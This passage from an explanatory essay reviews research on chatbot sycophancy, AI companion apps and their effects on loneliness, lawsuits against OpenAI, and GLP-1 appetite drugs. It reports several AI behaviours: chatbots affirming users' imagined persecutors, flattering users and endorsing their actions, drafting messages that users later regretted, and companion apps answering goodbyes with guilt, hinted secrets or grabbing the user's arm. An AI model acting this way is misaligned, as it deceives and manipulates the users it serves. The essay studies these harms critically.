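Sharma's team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, looked for harm in ordinary use by having AI classifiers sort 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The classifiers checked for three risks: that the conversation would give the user false beliefs, that Claude would make moral judgements for the user, and that it would take over the user's personal decisions or messages. In some conversations, Claude told people that imagined persecutors were real. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

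Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

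These are shares of conversations, and the share of people affected could be very different. If a different 76,000 users had these conversations each day, the problem would affect many people within a year. If the same few thousand people each had many of them, it would be concentrated in a small group, as problem gambling is.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when the text showed that a user had then acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, and one complained that "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

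This comparison involves different users, so it doesn't show people changing their minds about the same conversation. Some of the high ratings may also be deserved, since a person who gets help with a difficult message has reason to be pleased. Still, the pattern suggests that users lower their ratings for a harm only after they notice it. Training on immediate approval would therefore miss most regrets, and collecting the ratings later wouldn't help with the false beliefs.

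The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

### Whether developers have reason to stop flattering

Developers can train against flattery directly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a training signal. On its own test, which uses prompts designed to draw out flattery, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than a model it had released in August.

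These improvements are probably real, but they depend on the test. Cheng's team tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025, and even the least flattering endorsed users' actions about twice as often as people did. Those figures may not describe the chatbots of late 2026. When Anthropic had its new models continue conversations in which older models had already begun to behave badly, the new models changed course appropriately in only 10 to 37 per cent of cases.

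They also argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it makes people want to return. The GPT-4o episode counts against the strong version of this claim, since OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though its test users had liked it. Developers also want to sell AI to businesses, and a business loses money if an assistant approves a faulty contract or praises code that doesn't work.

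This incentive is strongest where mistakes are easy to notice. Broken code fails when someone runs it, but a person who takes bad advice about a marriage may never learn what better advice would have done. In Cheng's experiments, flattery made people trust the chatbot more, so a company could profit from a chatbot that seems trustworthy but isn't. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to make chatbots candid about spreadsheets sooner than about their users' behavior.

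### The lawsuits against OpenAI

American states are now trying to deter AI companies from making chatbots that flatter users. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, asking about advertising, sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

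On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

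OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company mentioned parental controls and break reminders, said that no system can be perfect, and offered to work with states on industry-wide policies. California filed its own suit in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

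The allegation of intent goes further than OpenAI's own account of April 2025, in which the company said it had misread its users' approval. Seven private suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, as MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports. Internal documents could show which account is closer to the truth. The states might win even if that question isn't settled, because a court could find OpenAI's safety claims misleading whether or not the company meant its chatbot to flatter users.

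## AI companions

The states suing OpenAI object that ChatGPT imitates human emotion. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai openly sell that imitation, through characters that act as the user's friend or partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that Character.AI has 28 million active users. XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, has more than 660 million users.

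### What company used to guarantee

For most of human history, people without company were in danger. Someone with a broken leg, or a Hadza hunter who came home with nothing, ate only if others shared. Loneliness probably works somewhat like hunger, as an unpleasant feeling that pushes people to look for what they lack. According to attachment theory, distress also makes people seek out someone protective. Bowlby developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers, and later researchers extended it to adults.

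People can't know in advance who will help them in a famine, so they rely on cues such as who listens, who remembers their troubles, and who seems pleased to see them. These cues used to be fairly reliable because giving them required sacrifice. A friend who spent the evening listening could not spend it with someone else, and had needs too. An AI companion can give the same cues to millions of people at once, at any hour, without needing anything in return.

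De Freitas compares AI companions with other things people become attached to. A dog is available and doesn't judge, but it can't discuss a bad day. A friend can, but is sometimes busy or critical. AI companions combine apparent empathy with constant availability, so he calls them "hyper attachment objects". The idea resembles that of a supernormal stimulus, but he only compares features in a table and doesn't measure how people respond to them.

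AI companions lack some of what friends provide. A companion can't bring soup, hold a hand or introduce the user to other people. It doesn't need the user, and it hasn't chosen the user over anyone, as a friend does by turning down other invitations to see them. It would be equally warm to the next person who opened the app. Being someone's favourite is a positional good, so a company can't provide it to everyone by selling them companions that call them their favourite.

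A companion can, however, act as if it needs its user. De Freitas argues that this engages a second system, caregiving, which moves people to comfort anyone who seems distressed. A user who leaves such a companion gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone.

The attachment can be strong. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. But people who found Replika disappointing had presumably stopped using it before the survey.

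### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested whether chatting with an AI companion makes people less lonely. Participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with an AI that claimed to be human, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

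| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI helped about as much as the stranger, even when people knew it was an AI. The groups had only 32 to 58 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, but they got similar results with those people included.

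A larger experiment with 1,381 people compared a caring chatbot with an efficient, unemotional one. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring chatbot and 2.1 with the other. The caring chatbot also scored 71 on a measure of feeling heard, compared with 25 for the other, and De Freitas and colleagues think this explains much of the benefit. If so, the drive for social connection responds to signs of attention even when no one is actually listening.

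AI companions relieve loneliness only briefly. In another experiment, 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness fell by about six points in a typical session. But the sessions didn't become more effective over the week, and loneliness also drifted down among 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. Brief relief is still useful, but people who get it from a companion may stop looking for more lasting human company.

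Over a longer period, a human stranger may help more than an AI companion. De Freitas's 2026 paper describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants received $100 for finishing.

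The chatbot's design made little difference to loneliness. For the same amount of use, people who talked by voice ended slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. These differences were at most about 0.05 standard deviations. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell a little overall, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

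More worryingly, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship broke up in the second week would probably have become lonelier and also talked more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

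### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth by adjusting the model internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Using thousands of paired examples, the team trained a list of numbers, v, that pushes the model towards friendly, relationship-seeking answers. During each conversation they changed the activations at one layer of the model:

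new activations = original activations + λv

With λ at −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Adjusting λ worked better than written instructions, which a user can often override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions of an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or public policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

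At first, people found the warm versions (λ above 0) more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones gradually rose. People did not rate the warm versions as more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week people rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, and users of the warm versions gave ratings about 6 points higher. That sadness grew over the month, and faster with warmer versions, even as people felt less understood. By the end, users of the warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no significant effect of this kind.

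On average, attachment and enjoyment diverged, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a separation between wanting and liking. The interpretation is plausible, but sadness at an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The team also paid them to take part, so the study did not show whether they would have come back without payment. When the study ended, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but this share did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions.

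The results for individuals are less dramatic than the averages. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and their attachment rose over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Attachment did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23 per cent of people whose attachment rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. But attachment rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown both. In most people, attachment and liking rose or fell together.

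The comparison between versions is better evidence of a risk. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. There was one more for every 11 people who discussed their emotions with a warm chatbot instead of discussing policy with a cold one.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of about 0.5 and fell at 1, much as gull chicks pecked less at a rod that was too thick. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a λ of 0.28. From there, a developer who kept adding warmth until ratings stopped improving would end up close to the setting that produces the most attachment.

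After a month, people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones had equal emotional health, and their social health differed by a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. People who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The study did not randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot for the month, so these results can't show whether having one helps.

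### Leaving the conversation

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies to the goodbyes.

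| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at a secret, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm. The exception, Flourish, is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. The pattern suggests a company's incentives matter, but it doesn't prove the other companies wrote these replies on purpose. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce them without being told to, and a company that profits from longer conversations has little reason to stop it.

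The team then tested the replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 and stayed about 80 seconds longer. That is a short time, and some people may have replied out of politeness. Curiosity explained the extra time in this case, while the pushier replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

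Users may abandon apps that use the cruder tactics. In another experiment, people read an app's reply and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The rating was 46 out of 100 for a neutral farewell and 74 when the character grabbed the user's arm, but only 43 when it promised one more thing. Competition could therefore remove the offensive replies but leave the promise of one more thing, which is the most effective tactic.

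### Who uses companions

Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants in 2025 and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Of all those who had used AI for these purposes, 68 per cent had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and 5 per cent had used apps designed for companionship. Users overall tended to be younger, and people who used AI heavily in general were much more likely to use it in this way.

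American teenagers use companions more. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, cited by De Freitas, 72 per cent had tried one and 13 per cent used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI instead of a person. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers now use chatbots for these purposes, but the figure doesn't separate the two. When younger children are included, nearly two in three use chatbots, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

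*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model for any purpose in the past week, and that 69 per cent expected AI to weaken bonds between people. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than think they help. Americans may be too pessimistic about the short term, since people in the 15-minute experiment expected less relief than they got.

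### Replacing people or filling a gap

AI companions could make people lonelier by replacing human contact, or they could comfort people who have little of it. A simple comparison of users with non-users can't settle this, because lonely people have more reason to use a companion. Suppose half the population scores 60 for loneliness and the other half 30, and that a companion lowers any user's score by 5. If 30 per cent of the lonely half and 10 per cent of the others use one, users will average 47.5 and non-users 43.1, so the companion will look harmful even though it helped every user.

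Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This supports the replacement hypothesis, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could lower well-being, reduce human contact, and lead someone to rely more on a companion. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, although the researchers applied a statistical correction for this.

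Randomised trials have found that both using AI and giving it up can reduce loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among students at several universities who received an AI for six weeks than in a comparison group, and the students with the AI felt a stronger sense of belonging. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 gave it up for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and socialised more. The effect on loneliness was small, and the trial covered every use of AI, so some of the extra contact may have come from people asking colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

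These results are compatible, since a supportive app can help a new student who knows nobody even if a chatbot on every phone slightly reduces how often people turn to each other. On present evidence, companions do replace some human contact for the average user, but the effect is modest. It could be much larger for the few per cent who use companions every day, whom none of the trials tested separately. Some heavy users may also benefit greatly. In one survey, 3 per cent of Replika users said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

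A better test would randomly offer AI companions to isolated people and to people with plenty of friends, then count how often each group saw other people over a year. De Freitas suggests also measuring whether users feel responsible for the companion. If its pretended needs draw care away from friends and relatives, users who feel guilty about leaving it should withdraw from people the most.

### Rules in California and China

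California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. In September the state added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators to work out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The laws signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

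China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exempt customer service, education and work tools that don't. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that apps must give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, warn those who seem dependent, and intervene in a crisis. Providers may not excessively flatter users, manipulate their emotions or aim to replace their social lives. The rules also ban virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

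The reminders will probably achieve little. Nobody in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged even half an hour a day, so few ordinary users will reach a two- or three-hour limit. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not help much, since a chatbot relieved loneliness even in people who knew it was one. Rules against emotional manipulation are more likely to work, because they apply to the product and don't depend on the user's restraint. A regulator could check how apps respond when users say goodbye by repeating the audit of six apps.

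So far the only visible effect of the Chinese rules is on what companies offer. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen moved to disable customised humanlike characters before the rules took effect. This removes some companions altogether, including any that helped their users, and people can grieve for them. After Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. It is not known whether Chinese teenagers now spend more time with one another, which would be a better measure of success than the number of characters deleted.

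## Appetite drugs: changing the drive instead of the environment

Most remedies for mismatch change a product or limit access to it. Semaglutide (which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound) change the drive instead. People who take them live among the same cheap food as before but want less of it.

### How the drugs reduce appetite

After a meal, cells in the small intestine release the hormone glucagon-like peptide-1, or GLP-1. It helps the pancreas release insulin, slows the emptying of the stomach and acts on parts of the brain that control appetite. Enzymes destroy most of the hormone within minutes. Semaglutide activates the same receptors but has a half-life of about a week, so a weekly injection keeps them activated. Tirzepatide activates both these receptors and those for a second gut hormone.

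Drugs like semaglutide probably reduce appetite mainly by acting on the brain. Slower stomach emptying, their best-known effect, may matter least in the long run. In a 2021 experiment, Martin Friedrichsen and colleagues gave people with obesity semaglutide or a placebo for 20 weeks, then served them a lunch at which they could eat as much as they wanted. The semaglutide group ate 35 per cent less, although by then their stomachs showed no sign of emptying more slowly. The brain has GLP-1 receptors in regions that register hunger and fullness, and in regions involved in reward. In animals, the drugs weaken the dopamine response to rewarding things.

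Many users say the drugs silence "food noise", meaning intrusive thoughts about food. In a survey of 550 American semaglutide users, 62 per cent said they had thought about food constantly before treatment and 16 per cent said they still did. Novo Nordisk ran the survey, and respondents were recalling their earlier thoughts.

More direct evidence comes from a single patient taking tirzepatide, one of the people in whom Casey Halpern's team had implanted electrodes to study the brain's reward circuitry and loss of control over eating. For some months the patient had almost no food preoccupation, and the brain activity that accompanied it in other patients was nearly absent. Then the preoccupation and the brain activity both returned. The drugs' effect on craving may therefore fade in some people, though one case isn't enough to tell how often.

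### Weight loss in the trials

John Wilding and colleagues published the first large trial of semaglutide for obesity in 2021. The table compares it with the main trials of tirzepatide and three newer products. Retatrutide, an injection that mimics three hormones, was still experimental when Eli Lilly announced the trial result.

| Drug (highest dose tested) | Year of result | Weeks | Average weight loss | With placebo |
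|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide injection | 2021 | 68 | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Tirzepatide injection | 2022 | 72 | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Semaglutide pill | 2025 | 64 | 13.6% | 2.2% |
| Orforglipron pill | 2025 | 72 | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| Retatrutide injection | 2025 | 68 | 28.7% | 2.1% |

The retatrutide figure estimates the weight loss if everyone stayed on the drug, so it slightly overstates the drug's effect in practice. Some participants left the trial because they thought they had lost too much weight. The pills are weaker than the best injections, but orforglipron is simpler to manufacture and needs no refrigeration, which should eventually make it cheaper.

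Wilding's volunteers weighed 105 kg on average and lost about 15 kg on semaglutide. If each kilogram uses 22 kcal a day, someone who stays 15 kg lighter eats about 330 kcal a day less. The Dutch volunteers whose food was harder to chew ate 369 kcal a day less. So a different food supply could, in principle, reduce how much people eat by as much as semaglutide does. But nobody has tested whether the effect of texture lasts for more than a year, and shoppers could still buy softer food.

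Patients outside trials tend to do less well than trial participants. *Linking Pharmacy Claims and EHR-Derived Anthropometrics to Evaluate Real-World GLP-1 Outcomes* found that after six months, 33.5 per cent of people who started tirzepatide had reduced their BMI by at least a tenth, compared with 23.4 per cent of those who started semaglutide. Six months is early to judge the results, because doctors raise the dose gradually.

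Besides reducing weight, semaglutide cut the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent in a trial of 17,604 people with cardiovascular disease. Nausea and vomiting are common side effects, and rarer harms may include a form of sudden vision loss. A side effect that affects one user in 10,000 would be hard to detect in any of these trials, but it would harm 10,000 people if 100 million took the drug.

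### Who stays on treatment

People regain weight when they stop taking appetite drugs. In a 2024 trial by Louis Aronne and colleagues, everyone took tirzepatide for 36 weeks and lost 21 per cent of their weight on average. The researchers then switched half of them to a placebo without telling them. Over the next year that group's weight rose by 14 per cent, while those still on the drug lost a further 5.5 per cent. A mismatch explanation predicts this regain, because the drug changes neither people's genes nor the food that shops sell.

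Most people stop taking appetite drugs. eMarketer's *Ozempic era is bending the US obesity curve* reports that only 32 per cent of American patients with obesity are still taking the drug a year after filling their first prescription. A study funded by the drug company Amgen and summarised by epocrates found that half had stopped within a year. Patients stop because of side effects, because they have lost enough weight, or because they can't pay. According to eMarketer, 56 per cent of American users find the drugs hard to afford, and 19 per cent of employers covered them for weight loss in 2025.

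Access to appetite drugs is improving. In late 2025 the US government negotiated lower prices for Wegovy and Zepbound and announced a plan to cover obesity drugs through its programmes for older and poorer people, as Gallagher describes in *A Path Forward* (2026). Semaglutide's main patents also expired in India and China in 2026, which allows cheap copies. For now, though, the people who can most easily buy them are those who could already afford fresher food.

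### Whether the drugs have reduced obesity

The US obesity rate has probably begun to fall. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults with obesity fell from a peak of 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 36.8 per cent in 2026 (Witters, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*, 2026). Eleven per cent of adults were taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, and 15 per cent had done so at some time. Medical records show a smaller decline, from 42.3 per cent of patients in 2021 to 40.7 per cent in early 2026 (Epic Research, *GLP-1 Use Has More Than Quadrupled Since 2021*, 2026).

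The best measurements come from a survey that weighs people instead of asking them their weight, but they are less conclusive because the survey is smaller. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) reports that obesity was 42.4 per cent in 2017–2018 and 40.3 per cent in 2021–2023. Given the survey's margin of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 3. The survey also recorded a small dip between 2010 and 2012, which soon reversed. The drugs are unlikely to have caused the latest dip, since obesity fell among people under 40 and over 60 but rose slightly among those in between.

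Gallup's results by age are more consistent with an effect of the drugs. Witters and James report in *Obesity Rate Declining in U.S.* that between 2022 and 2025 obesity fell most among people aged 40 to 64, who also used the drugs most. But it didn't fall among people over 65, 11 per cent of whom reported using the drugs.

A rough calculation suggests that the drugs explain only part of the decline. Among patients who had used them, the share with obesity fell from 75 to 69 per cent, according to RTTNews' *New Epic Research Data Links Growing GLP-1 Use With Falling Obesity Rates*. If 15 per cent of adults have used the drugs and their obesity rate is 6 percentage points lower as a result, the national rate would be 0.9 points lower, less than a third of the fall Gallup found. The drugs' contribution could be larger, because new users with obesity keep joining the group, which masks some of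 the improvement among earlier users.

Changes in habits since the pandemic may account for some of the rest. *Is the US seeing a turning point in obesity rates?* (Fuchs, 2026) also cites a forecast that obesity will rise to 46.9 per cent by 2035. The epidemiologist Benjamin Rader told Fuchs that many such forecasts rely on data from before the drugs became popular.

### Alcohol and other addictions

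Some patients on these drugs noticed that they had also lost interest in drinking. The best test so far is a Copenhagen trial, which Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. Its 108 participants had obesity and wanted treatment for their drinking. All were offered therapy, and half also received semaglutide for 26 weeks.

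Both groups began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30, which for a man meant days with at least 60 grams of alcohol, or most of a bottle of wine. By the end, the semaglutide group reported about five such days and the placebo group about nine. The semaglutide group's share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points, from 57 per cent to 16 per cent, which press coverage, including NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), wrongly described as a 41 per cent reduction.

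A blood marker of drinking fell in the semaglutide group and didn't change in the placebo group, even though people on placebo said they had cut their drinking by almost half. Either they exaggerated, or they had already cut down before the first blood test. The marker makes the drug's effect more believable. This is useful because many participants could probably guess what they were taking, since 57 per cent of the semaglutide group felt nauseous, compared with 7 per cent on placebo.

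Other trials are less encouraging. An older drug of the same type, exenatide, didn't reduce heavy drinking among 127 patients overall. It seemed to help the 30 who had obesity, according to *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, but results from such a small subgroup can easily be misleading. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, a nine-week trial with 48 people, a low dose reduced craving and some measures of drinking but not others. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, report that semaglutide pills reduced heavy drinking days but failed the trial's main test, a laboratory measure of craving. They conclude that the drugs mostly limit how much people drink at a time. No trial has shown lasting abstinence or any benefit after treatment ends.

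*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Evaluating the Role of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Sarma, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) pooled three alcohol trials and found no significant effect on the number of alcohol-free days. But the result was compatible with anything from 18 fewer alcohol-free days to 14 more, so it is weak evidence either way. The review also describes the Copenhagen participants as about 70 per cent men, when half were women.

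Its finding on smoking is more informative. Across four trials, people on the drugs smoked only about half a cigarette a day less than others, a difference that could be due to chance. In individual trials, exenatide helped some smokers quit when they also used nicotine patches, while dulaglutide, a similar drug, added nothing to an established anti-smoking medicine. *The potential role of GLP-1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* describes a trial in which 46 smokers who weren't trying to quit smoked less on semaglutide.

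So far the drugs have reduced smoking less reliably than drinking, which we wouldn't expect if they weakened wanting in general. One possible reason is that alcohol, unlike nicotine, contains calories and passes through the stomach, so a drug that makes people feel full or sick could reduce drinking without affecting addiction itself. In Copenhagen, the people on semaglutide who lost the most weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking the most. But brain scans in the exenatide trial showed that reward regions responded less to pictures of alcohol. Singh and Das suggest comparing the drugs with treatments that cause the same weight loss by other means, which would help to separate the two explanations.

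There is little evidence for other addictions. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* found 33 registered trials, of which 24 were on alcohol or tobacco and none were on cannabis. The claim that one injection reduces every compulsion, from gambling to shopping, still rests mainly on anecdotes.

### Whether other drives could have such a drug

These drugs let adults choose to weaken an evolved drive instead of having to resist it by willpower or give in to it. The industrial progress that made calories cheap also produced this remedy, but only after a long delay. American obesity rose from 15 per cent in the late 1970s to 23 per cent about a decade later, according to Fryar and colleagues, and semaglutide was not approved for weight loss until 2021. AI may find promising drugs faster, but testing the effects of a year's treatment will still take a year, while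 a feed or a chatbot can change every week.

Appetite was also a relatively easy target. The body has a hormone that helps to end a meal, and chemists made a version that lasts longer. Researchers know of no comparable hormone that makes people feel they have had enough admiration or company. Opioid blockers such as naltrexone have helped some gamblers in small trials, but the benefit was much smaller than that of the appetite drugs.

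Treating the desire for status has an additional problem. The benefit of eating less doesn't depend on how much other people eat, but someone who stops caring about rank may lose jobs and partners to people who still care. As with leaving TikTok, a person might want the treatment only if everyone else took it too.

A drug for loneliness could work so well that a patient felt no need for company, and might end up calm but isolated, without help in an emergency. Appetite drugs already carry a mild version of this risk. In Copenhagen, 24 per cent of the semaglutide group developed an aversion to food, and some users elsewhere miss looking forward to dinner. There is little sign of a general loss of pleasure. In a pooled analysis of over 3,000 participants in the semaglutide trials, depressive symptoms were no worse on the drug than on placebo, though the trials had excluded people with recent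 severe depression.

Food sellers may also adapt to the drugs. Sylvia Hristakeva and colleagues found that American households cut their grocery spending by about 5 per cent within six months of a member starting one of these drugs, with larger cuts for crisps and similar snacks. Food companies have therefore lost some of their best customers and have reason to win them back. A speaker in the National Academies' *Roundtable on Obesity Solutions 10th Anniversary* (2025) explained that market researchers can already match purchases to medical records of who takes the drugs. So far the visible response has been fairly harmless, such as Nestlé's small, high-protein frozen meals. But a company could also test recipes on people taking semaglutide and keep the ones they still overeat. Nobody has shown that such a food is possible, but companies developed the original snacks in the same way.

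### Changing desires or changing surroundings

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. A treatment that weakens an unwanted craving serves the person's considered wishes without taking anything away from people who eat cheap food and stay well. People also don't have to wait for a government to act before using it.

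Timing also helps. Someone on a diet has to refuse food many times a day, often when hungry, whereas someone on semaglutide decides once a week, usually in a calmer moment. This is like giving Alice, who kept overriding her own ban on fast food, a rule she could cancel only from the next day. The drug also wears off within weeks, so users who dislike the change can reverse it. That makes the drugs easier to defend as a choice, although the weight regain makes them disappointing as a cure.

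One objection is that treating individuals reduces the pressure to fix what is harming them. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that companies promote individual solutions partly for this reason. Experiments by David Hagmann and colleagues provide some evidence that the pressure does fall. People became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a small nudge towards green energy. Whether semaglutide has weakened support for food regulation is unknown. If it has, people who can't afford or tolerate the drug will be worse off than before it existed.

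Another danger is that people will change their desires to suit conditions they ought to reject. An employer could find it cheaper to offer staff a pill that stops them missing their families than to send them home at five. In 2013, Brian Earp and colleagues considered a similar case, that of drugs that would end love. They concluded that such drugs could be justified for someone trapped by love for a violent partner, provided that person wanted them. This condition is sensible but hard to enforce, since someone under enough pressure will ask for the pill. If AI made mind-altering treatments cheap, as they are in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the problem would extend to every drive that someone else found inconvenient.

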